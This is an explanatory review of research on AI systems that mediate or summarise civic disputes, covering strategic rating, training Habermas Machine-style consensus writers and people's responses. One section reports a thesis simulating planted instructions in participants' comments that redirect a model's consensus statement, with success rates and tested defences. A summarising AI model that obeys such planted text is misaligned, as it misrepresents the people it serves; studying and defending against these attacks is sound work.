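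Rankings limit exaggeration because a rater can put a draft last but can't report how much she dislikes it. Raters can still gain by misreporting their preferences, even under the Schulze method. Suppose again that four of nine residents rank three drafts P, Q, R, two rank them Q, R, P, and three rank them R, P, Q. P wins, which is the worst result for the two residents who like Q best. If those two move R above Q, R beats both of the other drafts by 5 to 4, and they get their second choice instead of their last.

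One way around the theorem is to assume that people have only certain kinds of preferences. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered options along a line, where each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. People report only their favourite points, and the rule picks the median. Suppose five residents say how much room a summary should give the opponents of the closure, on a scale from 0 to 10, and answer 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The median is 5. The resident who said 8 gains nothing by saying 10, because the median stays at 5. She can change it only by naming a number below 5, which would move the result further from 8. If the council used the mean instead, saying 10 would raise the result from 5.4 to 5.8.

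Moulin also showed that every efficient, strategy-proof rule of this kind that treats people alike is a median, sometimes with fixed ballots added. A plain median over individuals favours the larger of two sides, and fixed ballots can help with this. Each side could submit its own median as a single ballot, and the council could add a fixed ballot at 5. Neither side could then gain by exaggerating, and the larger side could not win by numbers alone. But whenever one side's median is below 5 and the other's is above it, the result is 5, so the council has in effect chosen the answer.

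Summaries can also differ in tone, length and which arguments they include, and people may disagree about all of these at once, which a single line cannot represent.

### Training on ratings that may be false

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended this analysis to the training of AI models. They describe each possible output by a set of features and assume that a rater's liking for it is a weighted sum of those features. Their example against maximin training has two raters and two options, *a* and *b*:

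- Option *a* has a value of 1/2 on both features, while *b* has 3/4 on the first feature and 0 on the second.
- Rater 1 cares only about the first feature, so *a* is worth 0.5 to her and *b* is worth 0.75.
- Rater 2 cares about both features equally, at a weight of 1/2 each, so *a* is worth 0.5 to him and *b* is worth 0.375.

Maximin picks *a*. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as she likes the first, *a* appears worth nothing to her, and *b* wins. In the Harbour Street dispute, she might be a shopkeeper who doesn't mind reading the cyclists' arguments but pretends they offend her.

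In another of their examples, the method maximises average satisfaction, and a single dishonest rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. The method then chooses an option that is almost worthless to everyone else.

Preventing strategic answers completely can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, a fully strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average, or a fifth for five raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only methods that obey one rater or choose from a fixed pair of options. Obeying one of five raters gives low average satisfaction when the other four want the opposite.

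They therefore propose a method that removes most of the incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's weights from a series of comparisons, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the output that does best under a cautious reading of those medians. Exaggerating a weight usually leaves the median where it was, as on Moulin's line. A rater can still gain a little by lying because the estimates are noisy, but the limit on that gain falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would halve it.

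This protection depends on being able to adjust each feature independently, which a writer often can't do. In a summary of fixed length, more room for one side means less for the other. The argument that the method works well also assumes that the median weight is close to the average, which may not be true in an uneven dispute. If 60 of 100 raters give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40 give it −1, the average is 0.2 but the median is 1, so the method follows the larger side's preference. The paper consists of proofs and has no experiments with people.

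Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, get a more encouraging result by breaking the problem into many choices between two answers. People vote on each choice separately, and extra votes for an answer can never hurt it. A rater who votes for the answer she likes less can therefore only harm herself, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply with only two options. Another rule of this kind picks a rater at random for each choice and follows that person's preference. A single trained model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery by giving each answer with a suitable probability.

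To measure how much welfare such rules would lose, Wojtowicz and colleagues applied them to existing data on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers. The last dataset covered 2,387 people. Random selection lost only a limited part of the best possible total welfare, although some people did worse than if the model had chosen its answers at random. In theory the loss has no limit. It is greatest when a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. The Harbour Street residents who cannot walk far from a car park could easily be such a group.

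Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons amounts to picking a rater at random, and is strategy-proof if raters always choose the answer they prefer. This seems to contradict *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review reporting that pooled training works like a Borda count and gives raters reasons to misreport. In a Borda count, an option's score depends on how many other options people rank below it, so a rater can hurt a strong rival to their favorite by ranking weak options above it.

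The difference probably lies in how developers use the trained model. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the model gives each answer with a probability that reflects the raters' votes. If a developer instead generates sixteen drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, raters again have a reason to push down a strong rival. The Borda result is therefore more relevant to summaries that a reward model selects.

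Strategy-proof random selection also requires the developer to fix each person's weight before seeing any answers. To give two sides of different sizes equal influence, the developer has to ask people which side they are on and weight them accordingly. Impostors can then gain by lying about their side.

### Lotteries, payments and different questions

Gibbard returned to the problem in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), this time for voting rules that use a lottery. Drawing one ballot at random and following it treats everyone equally and leaves voters no reason to lie. But a summary of a dispute chosen this way may not please both sides, because the person drawn will often choose a text that argues her own case. The survey by Stray and colleagues gives an idea of how much is lost. Answers that argued one side averaged about 0.75 with that side and just under 0.5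 with the other, so a coin toss between the two sides' answers would give each side about 0.61 on average. Balanced answers got 0.68 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals.

Assigning texts to raters at random is more practical. Each participant in that survey rated four of 1,600 answers, so a person who wanted to lower one answer's score had a 1 in 400 chance of seeing it. Inviting raters at random also makes it difficult for a campaign to fill the panel with its supporters, but it requires a reliable list of the people affected, and enough of those invited have to take part. Neither measure stops a rater from lying about the text she is given.

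Peer prediction pays people for honest answers when nobody can check them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions two versions. In output agreement, two raters earn money when their answers match. In the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn a bonus if their own answer turns out to be more common than predicted. If raters expect 40% to call a text fair and 55% do, those who called it fair get the bonus. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so each person should expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted.

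Another payment scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each participant according to how much her report leaves everyone else worse off. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts it to people who compare ways of allocating a resource. A council that used it for a public summary would charge residents for influence, which would be hard to defend when some can pay much more than others.

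All these payments work only if people care more about the money than about the text. That may be true of crowd workers, but a shopkeeper who expects to lose half his customers is unlikely to change his rating for a few pounds. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) does consider workers who misreport to gain long-term influence over a model, on platforms such as the navigation app Waze. But nobody can confirm that a resident really finds a summary unfair in the way that other drivers can confirm a traffic jam.

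The easiest remedy is to ask the rater whether a text fairly includes her view, instead of whether she approves of the text. She can lie in answering either question, but the fairness question removes one sincere reason for a low rating, and she may be more reluctant to call a fair text unfair than to say she disapproves of it. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, balanced answers scored almost as well on fairness, on average, as answers that took the rater's own side. If fairness ratings of balanced answers fell sharply once raters knew they could change the text, strategic rating would be a likely explanation.

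People have tried some of these remedies, but not under the conditions that matter most. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments ranked drafts, and the survey respondents answered the fairness question about randomly assigned texts. Neither study set out to test strategic rating, and the survey's ratings did not change any text. The papers on strategy-proof training give proofs or calculations from existing data, so they don't show how people would behave if they knew the rule and cared about the outcome.

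### Planted instructions in participants' comments

A participant can also bypass the ratings and target the model that writes the summary. Language models process the developer's instructions and the comments they summarise as one stream of text, so instructions in a comment may redirect the summary. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks on models that write consensus statements.

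The comments came from a 2023 experiment with the Habermas Machine in the United Kingdom, in which groups of about five people gave their opinions on policy questions. For 62 of the questions, Gudiño-Rosero replaced one participant's comment with a planted instruction for or against the proposal. Seven fairly small language models then wrote consensus statements from the original comments and from the altered ones. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The analysis kept only the 35,521 pairs of statements in which the original statement matched the majority view. The main measure was the share of pairs in which the planted comment changed the label.

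For all seven models, the easiest statements to shift were the ambiguous ones, which came from groups that were evenly split or mostly unsure. When the planted comment supported the proposal, 79.2% of the ambiguous statements changed to agreement, compared with 58% of the statements that had originally disagreed. When it opposed the proposal, 49.2% of the ambiguous statements and 35.3% of the agreeing ones changed to disagreement. This is a serious problem for mediation, because closely divided groups are the most likely to want a mediator.

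In nearly every model, the attacks succeeded more often when they favoured manifesto positions of right-wing unionist parties than when they favoured those of left-wing parties that support independence for parts of the UK.

Gudiño-Rosero then tested a series of defences on one model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B. Without any defence, 57.9% of its statements changed. Using a second model to detect and delete suspicious comments reduced this to 47.7%. Converting each remaining comment into a stated position and a short list of reasons reduced it to 41.6%. The largest improvement, to 20.2%, came from reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for counting the participants' positions before writing.

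The detector had caught 99.3% of the planted comments without flagging any genuine ones, yet nearly half of the statements still changed. Most of those failures probably did not come from obeying the attacker. Gudiño-Rosero reports that untrained models are bad at working out what the majority thinks, and the measure already accounted for the deleted participant. An untrained model with a calculator for counting positions got the failure rate down to 29.6%, which also suggests that poor counting caused many of the failures. When there was no attack, about 15% of statements written with the full defence took a different position from those of the undefended model.

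A rate of 20.2% is still high for a public consultation, and attackers can study any detector that developers publish. The training also taught the model to follow the majority. In a group split three to two, a statement can pass this test even though two of the five people would reject it.

The simulation covered only the writing of the first statement. In the original experiment, participants then ranked several drafts and criticised the winner, which would have given them a chance to reject a hijacked statement. That check would work best against crude attacks, since participants would find it harder to notice a planted comment that tilted the statement only slightly, particularly if every draft drew on the same altered comments.

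## Training experiments: how models learn to write widely endorsed texts

Much of this work goes back to a 2022 DeepMind experiment. Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to read a few people's opinions on a political question and write a statement that the whole group would accept. Participants rated their agreement with each statement, so the model learned to write consensus statements. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses ratings from people on each side to train a model to describe a dispute, although much the same method should work with a different survey question.

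### From opinions to a trained model

The researchers needed many questions on which reasonable people disagree. They wrote 152 by hand, including one on whether to cut the BBC's subsidy, and had Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, write more in the same style. After removing repeats and questions likely to attract extremist answers, they had 2,922. They set aside 302 of these to test whether the model could handle topics it had never trained on.

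UK residents took part online in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question. The language model Chinchilla generated several statements from the question and the opinions, and everyone rated the statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. The study had 3,211 participants and cost about £46,000.

To train the writer, the researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on 3,880 statements from two rounds of data collection, all with an average quality rating above 5. No human had to write examples, because enough of Chinchilla's own early statements were good. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted the writer to still produce statements with different stances to choose from.

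The reward model takes the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and returns a score for how much that person is likely to agree with the statement. It was trained on 10,434 pairs of statements. In each pair, the same participant had rated their agreement with one statement more than a point higher than with the other. Because the score depends on the person's opinion, the same statement can score high for one member of the group and low for another.

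When a new group submits its opinions, the writing model produces 16 statements and the reward model scores each one for each member. A welfare function, which was the plain mean in the main tests, combines each statement's scores, and the system returns the statement with the highest combined score. This step doesn't change the writing model, so a developer can switch welfare functions without retraining anything.

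### What training added

Bakker and colleagues compared the full system with the fine-tuned writer alone and with two versions of Chinchilla that had only a prompt. On about half of the rounds, the members of a group had started on different sides of the question. The results for those rounds were as follows:

| System | Rounds with a statement everyone accepted | Statements less divisive than the original proposal |
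|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned writer, best of 16 drafts | 40.8% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned writer, no selection | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Prompt with three examples | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Prompt without examples | 33.8% | 54.6% |

A statement counted as accepted by everyone if each member at least somewhat agreed with it, and each system had two attempts per round. Fine-tuning the writer did not make unanimous acceptance more common until the reward model also chose among the drafts. However, participants did agree more strongly on average with the fine-tuned writer's statements than with those written by prompted models. Even the full system failed to produce a statement that everyone accepted in about six of every ten divided rounds.

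The system's statements depended on what particular people had written, and were not just pleasant statements that anyone would like. To test this, the researchers sometimes hid one or two opinions from the writer without telling the group. The people whose opinions were hidden rated the resulting statements 0.47 points lower for agreement than the others did, but about the same for quality.

These systems did not always find a compromise. In one published example, a group of five considered whether the government should subsidise house prices. The system's statement opens with "We believe that the government should subsidize house prices" and then copies one participant's opinion word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle." Another member had written that the government should leave house prices alone. A system that maximises average agreement can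 take one side like this whenever most of the group leans that way.

Training mattered more than size. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained in the same steps beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter versions in about three quarters of comparisons, though it benefited from training data that the larger model had helped produce. The larger trained model beat the smaller one 59% of the time.

### The Habermas Machine step by step

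Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this method into a mediation procedure with revisions. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then makes a proposal:

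1. Each participant writes an opinion in private, usually in a group of five.
2. The writer, a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, reads all the opinions and produces many candidate statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes, using the Schulze method, and so picks the statements to show.
5. The participants rank the statements they see, and a second Schulze count, this time of real votes, picks a winner.
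6. Each participant writes a critique of the winner.
7. The writer reads the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and produces revised candidates. The system selects among them as before, and the participants rank the results.
8. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The main change to the selection step since 2022 is that the system uses predicted rankings instead of averaging predicted scores. In the fifth step's real vote, participants can correct only some of the reward model's mistakes, because they never see the candidates that the simulated election eliminated.

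Participants mainly rated statements by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?", which again trains the model to write consensus statements. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because they think it reports the outcome of a fair discussion, even if disagreement remains. A statement endorsed for that reason would be closer to an account of the dispute. A rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't show which reason a participant had.

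### Which parts do the work

Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to learn which ones mattered, testing three sets of groups with 1,692 participants in total. The simulated election, in which the system predicts each person's ranking and then counts the votes, contributed most to endorsement. This agrees with the 2022 results, where a better model for writing drafts made little difference to unanimity without a step that chose among them.

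The researchers tested the effect of the critiques separately. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time, but people might favour a later text simply because they have put more work into it. So everyone in 50 further groups wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the system, one that had read the critiques and one that had not. The statements based on the critiques still ranked higher, even after an adjustment for length. Participants also preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, but that comparison evaluated the whole procedure rather than the effect of the critiques.

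Tessler and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer Google model that was given only a prompt. The small fine-tuned model was better at predicting how participants would rank statements. This supports collecting ratings for the task, but it doesn't show that Gemini would write worse statements, because the comparison tested only prediction. Tessler and colleagues expected that fine-tuning a larger model would work better still.

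The comparison also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison with a current model. GPT-4o's predictions were fairly accurate in the abortion study by Fish and colleagues, which suggests that a prompt can sometimes be enough, though that study covered only one topic. A town council building such a system today would have to run the comparison itself before deciding whether to pay for thousands of ratings.

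### Choosing the words instead of the draft

Choosing among finished drafts works only if one of them is good, so Blair and Larson apply the welfare function word by word. Each participant has a language model, called a "policy", that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given that person's opinion. A general model, given all the opinions, generates a few likely next words, and the policies' probabilities determine which of them to keep.

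Suppose a statement begins "Harbour Street should". The table gives invented probabilities, under two participants' policies, for the next word and then a longer continuation.

| Continuation | Supporter's policy | Opponent's policy | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "close" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "improve" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "close for the school run" | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "improve for everyone" | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

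A program that looks only one word ahead and protects the worse-served participant will choose "improve", which commits the town to nothing. A program that looks further ahead will choose "close", because the opponent's policy assigns a fairly high probability to a closure for the school run after that word. A vague word leaves so many possible endings that no single one is very probable. Blair and Larson give the first program's tendency to hedge as a reason for searching ahead.

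The experiments used two kinds of search. Finite lookahead examines every continuation up to a fixed length, adds the first word of the best one to the statement, then repeats. In the main test, it considered two options at each of four steps, comparing 16 continuations each time. Beam search keeps several partial statements at once. It extends each with several possible words, scores each result by how well it serves the worst-served participant, and keeps the best four. After either search, a language model tidies the finished text, and the welfare function does not guide that last rewrite.

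The method depends on models responding to the right words. In one check, Blair and Larson told a model that a user favoured stricter gun laws and then changed "more strict" to "less strict" in a sentence about background checks. The model's probabilities shifted most at the changed word, as they should.

### A guarantee for lotteries only

Blair and Larson's proof of fairness applies to their lottery over complete statements, but a model can draw from such a lottery one word at a time. Suppose the fair lottery gives a probability of 0.5 to "Close the street at weekends", 0.3 to "Close the street on school mornings" and 0.2 to "Keep the street open". The model should then begin with "Close" with a probability of 0.8. After "Close the street", it should continue with "at" with a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Choosing every word this way produces each statement with the probability the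 lottery gives it.

Calculating the lottery is difficult because the number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. With three options per word, there are 81 four-word statements, the size of Blair and Larson's simulation, but about 3.5 billion twenty-word statements. Blair and Larson suggest choosing several words at a time to reduce the number of statements considered. The guarantee then covers only the statements that remain, and they prove that the loss has no upper limit, because the shortcut might discard the one statement that everybody liked. They have no guarantee for the searches that return a single statement, which is what most councils would want.

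They tested those searches on three questions from the Habermas Machine data, measuring perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the words a typical probability of one in four. They scored each statement by the highest perplexity among the participants' policies, so a lower score means a better result for the worst-served participant.

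Beam search averaged 2.87 and finite lookahead 4.18. The best of four ordinary drafts averaged 6.35, a prompted version of the Habermas Machine 9.67, and the original Habermas Machine's statements 15.69. The large gap may be misleading because the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, supplied both the policies that guided the search and the scores used to evaluate the results. Chinchilla wrote the original statements, so their higher average may just mean that Chinchilla's style was less predictable to Llama.

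### How predicted approval drifts from real approval

Every system so far chooses texts by predicted approval, and because predictions contain errors, the text with the highest prediction will often be one that the model has overrated. Suppose the real approval of 16 drafts and the errors in predicting it are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The draft with the highest prediction will look about 0.25 better than the average draft, but it will really be only about 0.125 better. If the errors are twice as large, it will look about 0.39 better but really be only about 0.08 better.

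In this simple case, selection still helps, though less than it seems to. But real approval can fall when a system optimises harder. Reinforcement learning and word-by-word search can lead to texts unlike any the raters saw, where the errors may be much larger. The system will tend to find those errors because it can't distinguish overrated texts from good ones.

In additional experiments, Blair and Larson generated statements on five questions with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and scored them twice, once with Gemma and once with Llama. Lower scores are better.

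| Method | Scored by Gemma | Scored by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 18.59 | 11.92 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 |
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 |
| Beam search, four partial statements | 7.84 | 10.16 |

Compared with a single draft, beam search improved Gemma's score by 58% and Llama's by 15%, while choosing the best of 50 drafts improved them by 60% and 36%. When GPT-4.1 ranked six methods on behalf of each participant, the best of 50 drafts also did better than beam search for the worst-served person. The scores varied a lot between runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but this pattern would be expected if beam search had partly adapted to Gemma's peculiarities.

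When beam search kept eight partial statements instead of four, its results worsened even on Gemma's score, from 7.84 to 12.56. Blair and Larson attribute this to the program discarding promising statements too early, so it isn't evidence of drift.

None of these judges was a person, so the most important comparison, between their scores and people's ratings, remains open. Blair and Larson compared a Llama model's probabilities with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The correlation rose when the model read more of what a person had written, but they describe it as "somewhat low" even with the full text. If a score follows people's ratings only loosely, a powerful search will find texts that score much higher than people would rate them.

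In a single run on the Bowling Green residents' proposals, beam search had by far the best score, 3.29 against 14.08 for the prompted Habermas Machine (lower is better). The beam search statement calls for better roads, housing and public transport in a community that is welcoming to everyone. The Habermas Machine's statement mentions traffic cameras, arts education, tenants' rights and support for refugees. A resident who had asked for traffic cameras might well prefer the Habermas Machine's statement, despite its worse score.

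Bakker and colleagues' comparison of welfare functions may show the same problem with real raters. The least satisfied member's real agreement was higher when they selected by the mean predicted agreement than when they selected by the lowest. They suspect that selecting by the mean already helped dissenters. Prediction error may also have contributed, because the lowest of five predictions is often low by mistake, while averaging cancels out some of the errors.

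A reward model can also learn to predict something that only correlates with approval. Tessler and colleagues found that length affected people's rankings and ratings of statements. A reward model trained on such data could score a draft higher for being long, and a language model trained against it would soon write longer drafts. Bakker and colleagues admit they don't know exactly why people preferred their system's statements, which may have been better written as well as more agreeable.

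Mild selection nevertheless worked when Bakker and colleagues tested their system with new participants, including on topics outside its training data. People still preferred the best of 16 drafts to an unselected one. Before this final evaluation, the researchers had also collected ratings of the improved writer's statements and retrained the reward model on them. Collecting new ratings as the writer changes is the obvious protection against drift, though it requires more of the human rating that a reward model is meant to reduce.

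### A recipe for equal approval

The DeepMind systems treat a group as a handful of individuals, whereas *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes training a model to write for opposing sides. The plan starts with about twenty contested American questions of value, fact or policy. Researchers would generate many answers to each question, leaning by different amounts towards either side. They would then ask people on each side whether each answer "includes a fair representation of your view", and identify the one with maximum equal approval.

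The next step is to train a model to write such answers. Stray suggests scoring each new draft by how close it is to the best-rated answer, using either a language model's critique or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Researchers would then test the model on questions outside the training data. They would ask a large sample of users to judge its answers for fairness, good argument and trustworthiness. Some users would first read an explanation of the neutrality rule. The researchers would also measure whether the answers changed people's opinions, and in which direction.

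Closeness to a known answer seems a weak training target. Changing "most economists agree" to "some economists agree" barely alters a text's embedding, but it could lose one side's approval. A very different answer might please both sides just as well. Training a reward model to predict each side's approval directly, as the DeepMind systems do for individuals, would probably be better. It would also use the ratings of unpopular answers, which show what each side objects to.

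Training then requires a formula that turns those predictions into a reward. Maximum equal approval requires finding the Pareto frontier first, which is awkward when the writer keeps producing new texts. Maximin uses only the predicted approval of the less satisfied side, so it would be a simpler reward.

Stray and colleagues have since carried out the rating step on a large scale, with some changes to the plan. They covered only questions about values. For each of 200 prompts, they collected eight answers: the ordinary responses of five AI models, one answer for each side, and a balanced answer. They have published the ratings, so anyone can use them for training.

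With 29,736 readings spread over 1,600 answers, each answer had about 19 raters, or nine or ten per side if the sides were equal in size. If ratings within a side have a standard deviation of 0.3, that side's average rating for an answer is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. That is too imprecise to pick the best of several similar answers, although a reward model could learn from patterns across all 1,600.

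Stray and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, and they left automated raters and better answers to future work. The later steps of the recipe therefore remain untested. A trained model would also have to beat the balanced answer, which took only a prompt asking GPT for one paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

### Related training work in 2026

No work from 2026 seems to train a model to write using the approval of opposing sides as the training signal, except for experiments with ratings from Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add context to posts. Several other papers deal with parts of the problem.

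*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) builds on an earlier proof about reward models that score a text as a weighted sum of its features. If such a model learns from comparisons made by different standards, it can give the higher score to a text that is worse by every standard, for example one that is both less helpful and more toxic. If the standards were the preferences of two sides, the model could score a draft above one that both sides preferred. The paper shows that this problem disappears under idealised conditions, in which the feature differences between compared texts are all the same size and spread evenly in every direction. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the problem by choosing carefully which drafts raters compare.

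*PAFO* (2026) addresses reward models that predict a majority's preferences better than a minority's. It measures how much probability the model gives to the choices each group made. A change counts as an improvement only if it raises this measure for at least one group and lowers it for none. Keeping a separate model for each group would take a lot of resources, so the method transfers what it has learned about the groups into a single model. The method could matter for a small side in a dispute, because even when predictions for the majority are accurate, a text may be chosen using bad predictions about the small side's members. Accurate predictions are necessary for winning a side's approval, but they do not guarantee it.

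Other work trains the model that writes the statement, but on different rewards. Gudiño-Rosero's defence against planted comments used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using the right headings, staying close in meaning to a statement written without the attack, and matching the majority's position. Some researchers reward coverage of the different views. None of these rewards involves asking participants whether they accept the statement.

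*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) comes closer to training for balanced answers. For each topic, a language model writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning response. An AI judge rates where each new answer falls between the two on a scale from 1 to 5, and the midpoint, 3, earns the highest reward. A bland or evasive answer could easily land in the middle, so the judge also scores helpfulness, and a second judge penalizes refusals and heavy hedging. After this training, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, scored higher for political consistency than every leading model in the comparison.

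The midpoint depends on the two responses used to define it. If the left-leaning response is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, an answer halfway between them will lean right. Conservatives and liberals may also dislike different things about an answer that an AI judge rates as perfectly central. Researchers could test this by showing the trained model's answers to people on each side and asking them the questions that Stray and colleagues used.

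## Deliberation experiments: AI mediators in groups of people

The most detailed evidence on how people respond to an AI mediator comes from experiments that Tessler and colleagues ran on the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants in the UK. In an hour, groups of about five people considered three political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. The machine's only input was their written opinions, which averaged 65 words, and, in most of the experiments, their critiques of its first consensus statement. The results apply only indirectly to summaries of disagreements, because the machine wrote consensus statements.

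### The contest with human mediators

To compare the AI with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. These bonuses could raise their pay by about half. In each round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the AI. Neither the mediator nor the AI could revise their statement after criticism.

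Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, a clear but modest margin. They also agreed with it more strongly and thought it was better argued. But the mediators were amateurs. A professional would normally talk to each party, ask questions and try out possible compromises, and the experiment doesn't show how the AI would compare with one. Tessler and colleagues put more emphasis on speed, because the AI took seconds and the mediators took several minutes. A council that can't afford a mediator for every dispute may care more about speed than about the preference for the AI's statements.

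The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. After an adjustment for length, participants still agreed more strongly with the AI's statements, but the main article doesn't report an adjusted result for the 56% preference. Adjusting for length can also understate the AI's advantage, since its statements may be longer partly because they cover more of what people wrote.

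In the experiments that included critiques, participants preferred the AI's revised statement to its original between 64% and 68% of the time. The separate test of the critiques suggests that participants were not just justifying their extra effort.

### Preferred, but not judged fairer

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the statements from the contest. They found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and more logical than the human mediators', and better at capturing the majority's view. They also thought the AI's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising.

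Descriptions of the study often leave out that the AI was no better at including the minority's position. The summary printed with the article even credits the AI's statements with higher "perceived fairness", perhaps because raters saw less of the writer's own opinion in them. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* does report this limitation, but it still presents the approach as fair.

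This result complicates the use of endorsement as a measure of fairness. The AI's statements won more endorsement from the groups, and outside raters saw several qualities that could explain this, but greater fairness was not one of them. A system trained on endorsement may therefore be learning to write clearly and state the majority's view well, which it could do while still treating the minority badly.

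An overall preference can also hide a split between the sides. Suppose 29% of participants are in the minority. If the majority chooses the AI 65% of the time and the minority only 34%, the AI is still chosen 56% of the time overall. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require reporting each side's preferences separately.

The result doesn't show that endorsement and fairness are unrelated. The mediators' statements may have been quite fair already, leaving little room for improvement, and 155 raters could have missed a small difference. Outsiders may also be poor judges of whether a text includes the minority's view, since they don't know which omission would bother a minority member. An outsider might have rated the account of Harbour Street as fair without noticing that it left out the minibus. Asking the minority members whether each statement fairly included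 their view would have been more informative.

### How opinions moved

Participants rated their own position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a proposal and the share who disagreed. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. After mediation, agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups. The average rise of about eight points is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

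Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect. In 75 more groups, 372 participants rated each other's opinions instead of AI statements, and agreement barely changed. The difference may come from having a mediator's statement, whether a human or an AI writes it. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's.

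Some participants may have deferred to the group without being persuaded. They knew that an algorithm had written the statement, but it was meant to express the group's opinion, and a person with a weak view might go along with it. Participants' own reports don't show whether this happened. In 60.3% of rounds they said their view had not changed, yet in 66.6% they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Many may have chosen it because they thought it was better written.

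Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved towards the majority. Repetition is therefore an unlikely cause of the shift, but deference is still possible, because a person can defer to one statement as easily as to several. The opinion-reading groups don't rule out deference either, because they never saw a text presented as the view of the whole group.

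A small pilot found a possible sign of deference. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 16 students in the Netherlands discuss two climate policies in groups of four. In one session, an AI summarised the discussion and suggested common ground. In the other, it introduced arguments from types of people missing from the group. When the AI looked for common ground, more students moved further in the direction their group already leaned. The pilot had only four groups and no sessions without an AI, so the result is a reason to investigate but only weak evidence.

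A better test would be to give some groups a statement the AI had written for a group with different opinions, and present it as a summary of their own views. If their opinions moved towards it just as much, deference would be the likely explanation.

The system was trained to write statements that people endorsed, and the changes of opinion were a by-product, whatever caused them. Such changes may be welcome when the goal is a consensus statement, but they would be a warning sign in a summary of the dispute. If one side kept losing members to the other after they read the summary, that side would have reason to distrust it, even if those members had called it fair.

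### Majorities and minorities

Members of a group disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments. Depending on the set of groups, the majority then grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. People were somewhat more likely to move towards the majority, but they often moved towards the minority too.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave to each camp. They used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". If the majority's opinions average 1 on this line and the minority's average 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The first statements gave the minority an average weight of 0.29, equal to its average share of the group. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

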